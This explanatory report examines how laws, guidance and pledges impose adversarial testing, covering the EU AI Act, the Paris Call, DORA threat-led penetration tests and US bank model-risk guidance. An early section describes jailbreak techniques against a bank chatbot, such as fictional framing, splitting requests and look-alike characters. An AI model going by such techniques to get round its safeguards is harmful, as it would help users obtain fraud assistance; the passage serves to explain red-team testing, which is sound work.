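# Mandatory and voluntary adversarial testing in the regulation of high-risk systems

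## What adversarial testing is and what makes a testing duty binding

Adversarial testing means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Banks test their computer networks this way, and AI developers test their models. Some laws require firms to do it, some supervisors only recommend it, and some codes mention it as one method among several. Small differences in wording may decide whether a firm has to test at all.

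Red teaming, in which a team plays the attacker or misuser, is the best-known form of adversarial testing. The name comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop game with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used the same colours in Cold War simulations, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began sending red teams against classified computer systems.

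### An attack on a network and an attack on a chatbot

In computer security, a red team is a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack", according to the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency. Suppose a bank hires one. A team member sends staff an e-mail that seems to come from the IT department, and one employee types in a password. The team uses it to log in, moves from that employee's machine to a server with wider access, and tries to reach the payment system. The bank's own defenders, the blue team, may or may not notice. Afterwards the bank knows one route a thief could have taken and whether anyone would have noticed.

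Adversarial testers of an AI model may try to make it do something it was trained to refuse. Suppose a developer has trained a bank's chatbot to refuse help with fraud. A tester asks how to open an account in a false name, and the chatbot refuses. The tester then presents the request as a scene in a novel, splits it into harmless-looking parts, or swaps some letters for look-alike characters. If any version works, the tester has found a jailbreak, an input that bypasses a model's safeguards.

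Testers often report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that work. For example, 12 successes in 400 attempts is a rate of 3%. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) uses the example of a banking chatbot to explain that the rate describes only one session, may differ if the test is repeated, and means little if the attempts have nothing to do with banking. A low rate can therefore result either from a robust chatbot or from unimaginative testing.

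A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Every model faces the same questions, so the scores are comparable, but a good score shows only how a model performs on those questions. An adversarial tester instead adapts each attempt to the model's last answer. One tool that Srivastava and colleagues review, ASTRAL, generates new test prompts automatically and found substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed test sets did. Benchmarks and red teaming are both forms of "model evaluation", which covers any structured test of an AI model's capabilities, tendencies or effects.

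An audit compares what a firm did with a stated rule, mostly through records and interviews. An auditor can confirm, without attacking anything, that a red team met in March and that engineers fixed what it found. A stress test applies extreme conditions, but without an opponent who searches for weak points as an attacker would. For example, a bank calculates whether its capital would survive a deep recession, or an engineer sends a website a hundred times its usual traffic.

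Majumdar and colleagues find no consensus on the scope or structure of AI red teaming, or on how to judge its results. They also think most current practice is too narrow, because testers examine the finished model but not the organisation, the users or the decision to build it. This is awkward for lawyers, because one firm could spend an afternoon on red teaming and another three months, and both could truthfully report that they did it. A legal text that requires only "adversarial testing" specifies the kind of test but leaves its depth largely undefined.

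### Six kinds of instrument

How binding a testing duty is depends first on the kind of document that contains it. The table lists these kinds of document from the strongest legal force to the weakest.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Does it bind by itself? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Yes | The EU AI Act |
| Delegated rule | An executive body, using a power in a statute | Yes, within the limits of that power | A delegated act of the European Commission |
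| Supervisory guidance | The authority that oversees the firms | No | US regulators' guidance on banks' models |
| Code of practice | Often experts, firms and officials together | No, though a statute may let firms rely on it to show compliance | The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
| Technical standard | A standards body | No, until a law or contract refers to it | An ISO/IEC standard |
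| Company pledge | The firms, sometimes with governments | No | The Paris Call of November 2026 |

A single article of law can provide for several of these. *Article 6*, the AI Act's rule on which systems count as high-risk, published online by the European Commission, requires the Commission to issue guidelines explaining how to apply the rule. It also empowers the Commission to alter the law through delegated acts that change the conditions of an exemption.

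The order in the lower half of the ranking is only approximate. The drafting rules of the international standards bodies, ISO/IEC (2021), state that a technical standard does not in itself oblige anyone to follow it, but that legislation or a contract can create the obligation by referring to it. In the EU, a firm that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard written at the Commission's request and recognised by it, can gain a presumption of conformity, which means the authority treats the firm as compliant until the authority shows otherwise. Such a standard may matter more to a firm than guidance does. The word "standard" can also mislead, because the "regulatory technical standards" in EU financial law are binding delegated rules.

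Instruments without legal force can still have an effect. The chapter *Drafting EU Soft Law Instruments as Persuasive Governance Tools* notes that EU bodies commonly use non-binding instruments and that these have considerable influence across many policy areas. It adds that the EU's many drafting manuals hardly mention them. Someone writing a code or guidance note therefore has few rules on how firm its language should be, and readers have less reason to rely on its choice of verbs.

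### Six questions to ask of a testing duty

1. **Whom does the text bind?** A duty on "providers", the companies that develop an AI model or system and put it on the market, does not reach a hospital that merely uses one.
2. **Is the verb "shall" or "should"?** The first makes a requirement and the second a recommendation.
3. **Does the text name the test?** If it does, a different test does not obviously fulfil the duty.
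4. **Who must carry the test out?** It could be the firm's own staff, an outside company or a public authority.
5. **What exceptions apply?** Some depend on facts that an outsider can check, others on the firm's own judgement.
6. **What follows from a breach?** The answer ranges from a fine, through an uncomfortable meeting with a supervisor, to nothing.

To tell whether a testing duty is binding, a reader has to check the verb and the type of instrument separately. Under the European Union's *Joint Practical Guide* (2015), drafters of binding acts in English generally write "shall", and drafters of non-binding acts must avoid imperative forms, so the verb in an EU act is good evidence of whether the act is binding. In an ISO/IEC standard, however, "shall" marks what a firm must do to claim that it conforms, and nobody has to make that claim.

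### One duty in five versions

A statute with the sentence "The provider shall conduct adversarial testing" leaves much undecided, including how long the tests last and who runs them. But a provider that runs no adversarial test has broken the law, and an inspector can establish that quickly.

If a rule reads "The provider should conduct adversarial testing," a firm can skip the testing without breaching any duty. A supervisor might ask why it didn't test, and some firms might test anyway to avoid friction with their supervisor.

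A clause that reads "The provider shall, where appropriate, conduct adversarial testing" still imposes a duty, but the firm is the first to decide when testing is appropriate. It can skip the tests for any model where it has a defensible reason, perhaps that the update was small or the use narrow. If the regulator later disagrees, the dispute is about whether the reason was good enough, which is much harder to settle than whether a test took place. Negotiators often use such phrases when they cannot agree on something firmer. The European Union's drafting guide warns them that the Court of Justice may read an unclear provision restrictively, producing the opposite of what they intended.

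The clause "The provider shall evaluate the model by methods such as adversarial testing" requires a firm to evaluate the model but lets it run only benchmarks, with no adversarial tests. It is unclear whether the example also sets a minimum level of rigour, and according to the same guide, illustrative clauses may cause problems of interpretation. By contrast, Article 55 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires model evaluation "including" adversarial testing, so a firm cannot replace adversarial testing with another method.

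A testing duty can include an exception, as in *"The provider shall conduct adversarial testing unless it has already tested a model of the same kind."* The provider may skip the test only if the exception applies. How much discretion this leaves the provider depends on how the exception is worded. Deciding whether a model is "of the same kind" takes judgement, while checking for "the same version number" would not. Article 6 of the AI Act has a fairly strict exception of this sort. A system in a sensitive area is not classed as high-risk if, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk of harm. The exception does not apply if the system profiles people, and a provider that relies on it must document why the system qualifies before putting it on the market, so that the regulator can inspect that reasoning.

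Together, these changes can produce a provision like "The provider should, where appropriate, use methods such as adversarial testing", which a firm can satisfy by doing nothing, without giving a reason.

There is still a respectable case for looser wording. ISO/IEC tell drafters to specify performance rather than design wherever they can, which leaves room for better designs. A standard for tables, for example, should require that a table stay standing under a given test, not that it have four wooden legs. Methods of attacking AI models change within months, so a statute that named a particular technique could soon have firms repeating an attack that no longer worked. But the same drafting rules also forbid phrases like "sufficiently strong", because a requirement has to be objectively verifiable, and a duty to test "adequately" is just as hard to verify. Naming adversarial testing as a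 category while leaving the technique open is a reasonable compromise, though it does not guarantee that the testing is any good.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting at which governments and AI companies agreed a declaration known as the Paris Call. In the full text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers of the most advanced models commit to "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators". The commitment applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The qualification about existing practices allows a company that has no practice of independent evaluation to argue that it need not start one. A company can also "support" an evaluation without giving the evaluators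 everything they ask for.

The wording on red teaming is weaker. Developers "recognize the importance" that internal governance "must mandate" it, along with other measures. Despite the word "must", the clause commits them only to recognizing that importance.

In a firmer passage, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation. This commitment is not qualified by "where appropriate". It adds nothing where the standards are already law, because firms must comply anyway, or where an authority has no standards. It would add something where an authority has recognised a standard that is otherwise voluntary.

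The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories and remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's page, dated a day later, lists nine governments and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, that the declaration contains no shared risk limits, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. CeSIA's criticism is fair on the sixth question, because the text provides for no sanction.

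### Systemic risk and high risk

The Paris Call also uses the phrase "cascading systemic risks", which bankers and AI lawyers understand differently. In finance, systemic risk is risk to the financial system as a whole, and it comes from the connections between institutions. For example, when one bank fails, its creditors take losses, others stop lending, and firms that had nothing to do with the first bank can go under.

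*Article 3* of the AI Act (European Commission) defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to such things as public health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread at scale. *Recital 110* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), an explanatory passage of the Act, gives major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors as examples. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon may therefore pose a systemic risk under the Act even if no bank is involved, while simple trading programs that all sell when the others sell could endanger the financial system and still fall outside the definition.

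Few companies develop models of this class. The Act presumes that a model belongs to it once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Drafters of the Code of Practice's safety chapter say in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they wrote it assuming only about 5 to 15 providers would face the duties for such models.

The Act treats "high-risk" as a separate category from systemic risk, although in everyday speech the most capable models and a national payment network are both high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk under the Act because it serves a purpose in a listed area such as hiring or education, or because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one. The category depends on use rather than capability, so a crude program that ranks job applicants can qualify. If a recruitment company builds that program on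 a leading general-purpose model, the company is responsible for a high-risk system and the model's developer is responsible for a model with systemic risk.

The two sets of duties also start on different dates. Those for models with systemic risk have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), EU legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 in the listed areas of use and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

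## Tests that the law spells out: penetration testing in finance

EU financial law sets out testing duties in far more detail than the AI Act does. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation, has applied to banks, insurers, exchanges and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It covers the security of their computer systems. Supervisors deal separately with the statistical models that firms use to price loans. Under DORA, the most important firms must have professional attackers try to break into their live systems every three years. A second regulation sets how long the attack must last and how much experience the attackers need.

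### Two testing duties in one law

Article 24 of DORA requires all but the smallest financial firms to run a testing programme. At least once a year, a firm must carry out "appropriate tests" on every system that supports its critical or important functions, such as payments. The testers must be independent, but they can be the firm's own staff.

Article 25 requires the programme to provide for "appropriate tests" and lists twelve, including vulnerability scans, source code reviews, performance tests, questionnaires and, last, penetration testing, which is an authorised attempt to break into a system. The list is introduced by "such as", so these are only examples, and nothing in Article 25 expressly obliges a firm that runs scans and code reviews to add a penetration test. A supervisor could still tell a large online bank that questionnaires are not an "appropriate" way to test a payment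 system, but it would have to justify that on the facts. The EU's Code of Practice for AI models presents its example methods in much the same way.

According to FMA's *DORA*, a guidance page from Austria's financial regulator, the law refers to no specific standards, so the regulator cannot recommend one. That is a fair description of the ordinary tests, but the second paragraph of Article 25 does require a particular test. Central securities depositories, which keep records of who owns which securities, and central counterparties, which guarantee trades, must perform vulnerability assessments before they deploy software or infrastructure. This specific requirement suggests that the items on the general list are options.

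Article 26 requires selected firms to carry out "advanced testing by means of TLPT" at least every three years. In threat-led penetration testing (TLPT), testers imitate real attackers in a controlled attack on live systems, under an authority's supervision. A selected firm that does not carry out a TLPT is in breach even if it performs all twelve kinds of test in Article 25 well. The firm cannot choose a different interval itself, but the authority may ask for a longer or shorter one.

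### The test from selection to attestation

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), a binding delegated rule, sets out the procedure.

The European Central Bank (ECB) decides which of the largest banks in the euro area must be tested, and national authorities decide for most other firms. The default list contains banks that regulators class as systemically important, payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the past two years, central securities depositories, central counterparties, and the largest exchanges and insurers. The authority can exempt a firm if it concludes that the firm's impact on the financial system or its technical risk does not justify a test. It can also add other kinds of firms, such as crypto-asset companies.

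The test starts when the authority notifies the firm, and most of the later steps have a deadline.

| Step | Deadline or duration |
|---|---|
| The firm submits a project plan and names the head of the test | 3 months after notification |
| The firm submits the scope of the test | 6 months after notification |
| A specialist company gathers threat intelligence | No fixed length, typically about 4 weeks |
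| The testers attack | At least 12 weeks |
| The testers submit their report | 4 weeks after the attack ends |
| The defenders submit their report, and both sides replay the attack | 10 weeks after the attack ends |
| The firm submits a summary of findings and a remediation plan | 8 weeks after the authority confirms that both reports are complete |
| The authority issues an attestation | No deadline |

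A firm that used every deadline in full and ran the attack for the minimum time would need about 14 months, plus time for planning and approvals in between.

A small control team inside the firm manages the test. Almost nobody else there knows about it, and the defenders (the blue team) must not, because people who expect an attack are more alert than usual. Participants refer to the test by a code name. The control team proposes which critical functions to target and must give a reason for each one it leaves out. The firm's management body and then the authority approve the scope. An explanatory passage of DORA, reproduced in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), leaves firms free to decide which functions to include and how many. The authority's approval limits that freedom, as does Article 26, which requires each test to cover "several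 or all" critical functions.

The control team also chooses the testers and a threat intelligence provider. A team of outside testers needs a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration and red team testing, two more testers with at least two years each, and five references from earlier assignments. Significant banks, which the ECB supervises directly, may use only outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority agrees, but they must use outside testers for every third test. The threat intelligence must always come from an outside company.

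That company finds out who might attack the firm and what a real attacker could learn about it. It looks for leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the firm's own, revealing posts by employees and stolen data for sale on the dark web. It then proposes scenarios, each with a plausible attacker and a target. The head of the control team picks at least three. Together, these must threaten the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. One scenario may involve a threat that nobody has yet seen. The authority must approve the intelligence report before the testers write their plan of attack, and must then approve the plan.

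The testers attack the systems that the firm uses for its daily business. They try to reach "flags", which are agreed targets such as the ability to release a payment, and report at least weekly to the control team and the authority's test managers. A real criminal group could keep trying for a year, but the testers have less time. If they still haven't got past a bank's outer defences after, say, five weeks, the control team may give them a "leg-up", such as an ordinary employee's login, so that they can spend the remaining weeks on the inner systems. The testers must mention any leg-up in their report.

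If the blue team notices the testers, the control team proposes a way to continue without revealing the test. If the attack seriously endangers data or services, the head of the control team may suspend the test. As a last resort, and with the authority's approval, the testers and the blue team can finish the test together, and the time they spend doing so counts towards the 12 weeks.

The control team tells the blue team about the test once the attack is over. The testers then report which flags they reached and how, and the blue team reports which of the testers' actions it detected, with log entries as evidence. Comparing the two reports can show, for example, that an alarm went off and nobody followed it up. Next, both sides replay the attack step by step. They also hold a "purple teaming" exercise, named for the mix of red and blue, in which they work openly together on the weaknesses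 they found and on anything the attack could not cover, such as a scenario the testers had no time to finish.

For each finding, the firm's remediation plan must give the root cause, the proposed fix, the expected completion, the staff responsible and the risk of doing nothing. The regulation sets no deadline for the repair. DORA requires firms to make sure they fully address the weaknesses their tests reveal, but the firm and its supervisor decide how quickly. This gap is noticeable because the earlier steps have deadlines set in weeks, although a single time limit would hardly suit both a weak password and a badly designed network.

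Finally, the authority issues an attestation that the firm performed the test according to the rules, so that authorities elsewhere in the EU can recognise the test. The attestation does not certify that the firm is secure. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which describes the method behind the regulation, explains that a test does not end in a "pass or fail". A bank can receive an attestation even if the testers reached every flag, and the authority can refuse one if the blue team knew about the test in advance, even if the bank's defences held.

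### How a voluntary method became compulsory

On 2 May 2018, before DORA, the ECB launched TIBER-EU ("threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming"), which national authorities could adopt if they chose (ECB, 2018). *Adopting TIBER-EU will help fulfil DORA requirements* (ECB, 2024) reports that by September 2024, 16 countries had adopted it and testers had carried out more than 100 tests. DORA's legislators required the detailed rules to be written "in accordance with the TIBER-EU framework", so most of the content of the binding method came from the voluntary one.

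Purple teaming, the joint exercise, was optional at first and is now mandatory. Under the first edition of the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework*, it "can be added" to the replay. Firms could use *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Best Practices*, an early guide hosted by the Dutch central bank (DNB), "on a voluntary basis". Under the delegated regulation, the control team "shall" conduct the exercise. The ECB then aligned its own framework with the law, and its *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025) lists mandatory purple teaming and strict timelines among the changes.

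Two other provisions became firmer. An annex to the first edition, copied online as *TIBER-EU requirements*, says that "experience suggests" a red team test of at least 10–12 weeks, while the regulation requires at least 12 weeks "in any case". In the first edition, the firm's board and the companies it had hired signed the attestation, but now the authority issues it. This may be the most important change, because the firm and its contractors no longer vouch for their own test.

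Some provisions became looser, however. The first edition gave testers two weeks to deliver a draft report, and the regulation gives them four. The first edition also provided for outside testers, whereas DORA lets many firms use their own staff. A deadline that every selected firm must meet probably has to be longer than one for volunteers.

In November 2025 the ECB explained how it applies these requirements to the banks it supervises directly, in its non-binding *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025). DORA and the delegated regulation determine what a bank must achieve, and the guide describes how to do it. Still, the guide interprets the law strictly. A TIBER test that a bank has chosen to undergo since DORA began to apply does not count as the mandatory test or postpone it, even if a national authority's team oversaw it.

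This is harsh on a bank that tested early, and it may discourage others from volunteering. The ECB's reason is that the test was voluntary. That makes some sense, because the mandatory procedure begins with the authority's notification, and a bank that could substitute its own test could also choose a convenient moment for it. But as a result, two tests with the same method, equally good testers and similar supervision can have different legal effects.

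According to the guide, when a mandatory test departs from the rules, the test manager first warns the bank so that it can correct the problem. If the bank does not, the ECB can stop the test and require a repeat, or withhold the attestation. The bank may carry on with the test for its own benefit, but it will not have met its duty under DORA.

### What the tests find

The best recent evidence comes from the United Kingdom, where DORA does not apply but regulators run a similar programme called CBEST. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) draws on 13 tests of banks, insurers and other financial institutions. Testers exploited unpatched systems, weak passwords and accounts with more access than their users needed. Some staff kept passwords in spreadsheets or on shared drives. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Networks often lacked internal barriers,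 and poorly tuned monitoring missed attacks in their early stages. Across the year's tests, the Bank counted 469 successful tactics.

These are mostly ordinary failings, though the testers were imitating state-backed hackers and organised criminals. The Bank does not say how many firms had each weakness, so the list does not show how common each one is. It does suggest that well-resourced institutions can have basic problems that their own controls have missed. In the same exercise, the firms rated their own handling of threat intelligence, and their scores exceeded the targets in every area. Threat intelligence is only one part of security, so the high scores do not contradict the test results, but they are a reason for caution about questionnaires, which Article 25 lists alongside penetration tests.

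### Cost, danger and the supply of testers

Threat-led tests can reveal weaknesses that cheaper tests miss, although the Bank of England's findings could be taken as evidence that they are a waste of money. A scanner can find an unpatched server for a fraction of the price, but it would not reveal that an attacker could get from there to the payment system with a password from a spreadsheet, or that nobody would notice. In the preamble to the delegated regulation, the European Commission explains that a conventional penetration test often examines a single system in isolation, while a threat-led test follows an attack through a firm's people, processes and technology. Firms with poor basic security would still learn more per euro from cheaper tests, and the ECB designed TIBER-EU for institutions whose technology is "sufficiently mature".

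The law also limits the total cost. The ECB gives expense as a reason for the usual three-year interval between tests, and DORA's preamble, as reproduced by Springlex, states that only a small percentage of firms should bear the costs. Companies in the same group that share computer systems can take a joint test, and customers of the same technology supplier can sometimes pool their tests.

Compulsory testing also has an economic rationale. *Disciplining digital risk* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, points out that one bank's security also protects the banks connected to it, so a bank that considers only its own losses may spend too little on security. The paper finds that scrutiny by supervisors can reduce this underinvestment, but its evidence comes from the ECB's cyber stress test, and penetration tests may not have the same effect.

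A more serious objection is that testing endangers live systems. A tester's mistake could crash a payment service or corrupt customers' data, and the harm could spread to other institutions. The regulation requires a risk assessment beforehand, forbids testers to disrupt critical functions intentionally, and makes them remove any malicious software they install. The ECB reported in 2024 that no noteworthy incident had occurred since TIBER-EU began. That is encouraging, but the ECB was promoting the framework, and smaller mishaps may not have counted as "noteworthy". Even if the report is accurate, about 100 tests without a noteworthy incident are statistically compatible with a risk of up to roughly 3% per test. Testing a copy of the system would be safer but would reveal little about how the real defenders respond.

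The experience requirements shrink the pool of testers just as the law increases demand for them. They also favour established companies, although references from ordinary penetration tests count, so a newcomer can build a record. In exceptional cases, a firm may hire outside specialists who do not meet the regulation's requirements on matters such as experience and references, if it takes and records measures against the resulting risks. According to the preamble, it must first show that no fully qualified provider is available. The authority can still object to the choice before the firm signs a contract.

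The exception does not extend to Article 27 of DORA itself, which requires testers to have specific expertise and insurance against negligence, among other things. The attestation was apparently meant to disclose any use of the exception, but the regulation's template refers to "Article 5(3), second subparagraph", which does not exist. The drafters presumably forgot to update a cross-reference, and the error can leave a firm unsure what that line of the form means.

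### Two lighter American rules

New York also requires penetration testing, but in far less detail. The state's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies (23 NYCRR 500.5) requires banks, insurers and other licensed firms to have procedures that ensure penetration testing at least once a year, from both inside and outside their systems' boundaries. A qualified employee may do the testing. The rule does not require threat intelligence, secrecy, a minimum length or supervision by the regulator, so a competent test lasting a few days could be enough. Some small firms are exempt, including those with fewer than 20 employees and contractors.

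New York relies more on personal accountability. Every April, a firm's most senior executive and its head of information security must sign either a certification that the firm materially complied with the regulation in the previous year or an acknowledgment that it did not. An executive whose firm skipped the test would risk signing a false certification.

The Safeguards Rule of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers financial businesses outside the banking regulators' remit, such as mortgage brokers, tax preparers and car dealers that arrange loans. It lets them replace periodic penetration tests with continuous monitoring, a system that constantly checks their networks for threats, faulty settings and other weaknesses. A business without effective continuous monitoring or a similar system must conduct a penetration test every year and a vulnerability assessment at least every six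 months. A business with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers is exempt from both requirements.

New York's original 2017 regulation offered the same choice, and the FTC drew on it when revising the Safeguards Rule in 2021. New York removed that choice in November 2023, so even a firm with excellent monitoring must now run the annual test.

The FTC's approach has advantages for a small business because monitoring works every day and can catch a fault that appears a week after an annual test. But while monitoring can reveal that a setting has changed, it takes an attack to show how far an intruder would get before anyone reacted. Poorly tuned monitoring was among the weaknesses that British testers exploited in 2025. The FTC accepts only "effective" monitoring as a substitute for testing, and a business that never attacks its own systems will find it hard to know whether its monitoring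 is effective.

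## Tests that supervisors recommend: model-risk guidance for banks

Banks test their computer networks and also the statistical models they use to approve mortgages, flag suspicious payments and estimate trading losses. US regulators have advised them on testing these models mainly through supervisory guidance, which creates no legal duty. But banks treated the main guidance document, SR 11-7, almost like law. In April 2026 the regulators replaced it with a shorter, looser text that does not cover chatbots or other generative AI.

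### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

On 4 April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7). The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused models. A model may contain an error, such as a wrong assumption about how often borrowers default. A sound model can also do damage if, for instance, a bank builds it for home loans and then uses it for loans on office buildings.

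The guiding principle is "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus rises when the model launches on time has the wrong incentive, and one who cannot follow the mathematics lacks competence. A junior analyst may have both but lack the influence to stop a head of lending who wants the model soon.

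The regulators recommended independent validation, generally by people who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the work if an independent party reviewed it critically. If validation revealed significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model until it had fixed them, or should use it only under very tight constraints.

Suppose a bank has built a model that predicts mortgage defaults from unemployment, interest rates and house prices. A validator first examines the design and the data, and might find that the developers used only years in which house prices rose. The validator then runs a sensitivity analysis, changing an input slightly to see how much the prediction changes. If raising unemployment from 5.0% to 5.1% triples the predicted defaults, the model is unstable. The validator also changes several inputs at once,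 because they can interact in unexpected ways. Other tests use extreme values, such as a 50% fall in house prices, to find where the model's predictions stop making sense.

Once the bank starts using the model, it compares the forecasts with what happened. SR 11-7 calls this outcomes analysis. One form is back-testing, which makes the comparison over a period that the developers did not use to build the model. The bank should also track how often loan officers override the model, since frequent overrides suggest it needs revision. The regulators recommended reviewing every model at least once a year.

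Effective challenge and the extreme-value tests are adversarial in spirit, because someone tries to find where the model fails. Sensitivity analysis is adversarial to the extent that the validator looks for failures. Outcomes analysis is not adversarial, because the bank only compares the model's predictions with what later happens.

Even the most thorough of these tests differs from red teaming because nobody plays an attacker. This matters little for a model of house prices but a great deal for a model that detects fraud, because thieves change their behavior to avoid being caught. A validator could follow SR 11-7 carefully, find that the model becomes unreliable for very large payments, and still miss that a thief can avoid detection by splitting one payment into twenty.

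### How guidance came to work like a rule

The regulators used "should" in the guidance where a legislature would have used "shall". But the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), states that all banking organisations should make their policies consistent with the "supervisory expectations" in the guidance. Examiners then checked whether banks had done so.

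Examiners have considerable power over a bank even when they cannot show that it broke the law. They inspect its records, question its staff and rate its management, and a poor rating can obstruct a merger or raise the price of deposit insurance. An examiner who found no evidence of independent validation could issue a "matter requiring attention", a finding that management was expected to address.

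The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted the 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, in 2017. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) generally does not apply to banks with less than $1 billion in assets, unless their use of models is significant, complex or unusually risky. The FDIC's *Model Risk Management*, an 11-page worksheet for examiners, takes its definition of model risk from that guidance and includes a recommendation as an item on the form. According to *Is Your Model Risk Management Program Mature Yet?*, a paper from the risk managers' association PRMIA, SR 11-7 "has become a mandate" for several banking institutions.

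Some readers inferred duties that the guidance did not contain. The annual review it recommended could simply confirm earlier validation work, and it called full validation good practice only "at some fixed interval". In 2025 the OCC explained that community banks did not have to validate their models every year. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* describes this as a correction of earlier misinterpretations. The OCC added that examiners would not criticise a community bank solely for how often it validated its models, if its approach suited its risks.

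An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, argues that SR 11-7 was more than advice because the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. But the Act defines rules broadly and mainly requires agencies to submit them to Congress before they take effect, so a recommendation can be a "rule" without binding any bank. The examinations are better evidence of how much force SR 11-7 had.

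### The looser text of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 text with joint guidance. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The agencies expect the new guidance to be "most relevant" to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that has many complex models or engages in activities unusual for a community bank. But a bank with $10 billion in assets and ordinary models can now reasonably assume that the guidance is not aimed at it.

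The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulations they adopted in 2021, which the new text cites, already barred examiners from criticising a bank for failing to comply with guidance, but stating the principle in the introduction makes it much easier for a bank to invoke. Under a footnote, the agencies may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who objects to a bank's testing must now argue that it is unsafe or unlawful, rather than that it departs from the guidance.

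The advice on testing has changed too.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tests | Banks "should apply a variety of tests" | Testing "may include a range of activities" |
| Sensitivity analysis | Banks should use it where appropriate to the model | Not mentioned |
| Extreme inputs | "Extreme values for inputs should be evaluated" | Not mentioned |
| Back-testing | Part of one of three core elements of validation | One of several forms that outcomes analysis can take |
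| Independence | Validators generally should not have built the model or use it | Quality depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure" |
| Regular review | At least once a year for each model | Timing and frequency vary |
| Use before validation | Where data or other limits prevent validation, with compensating controls | Also possible for "an urgent business need", with attention to controls |

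The revised guidance retains effective challenge, and the people who perform it still need expertise, "sufficient independence" and enough standing to bring about change. It omits most of the specific techniques, including the extreme-value tests, which came closest to adversarial testing. Banks can still use these techniques, but validators who want time to try to break a model can no longer cite a recommendation to do so.

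The wording is softer throughout. The agencies mostly describe what "sound practice involves" or what banks "generally" do. The word "should" appears only once, in a footnote about systems the guidance does not cover.

### Generative and agentic AI

Those systems are generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies left both out because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants, but not a chatbot that advises them. Under the footnote, a bank's own risk management "should guide" its choice of controls for anything outside the scope. On that basis, Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to confront the risks.

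In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, "in the near future". Agencies use such requests to gather evidence from the industry and the public, often before issuing new guidance. In mid-May the law firm Orrick (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

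By June, examiners were already asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, the umbrella group of state bank regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when reviewing banks' use of AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

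On 4 November the OCC followed with a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the federal government's new term for AI. The OCC (2026) says the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance leaves out. Testing is one of its 16 components. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), summarises that component in very flexible terms: how rigorous, frequent and independent the tests should be "may depend" on how much the use of AI matters to the bank.

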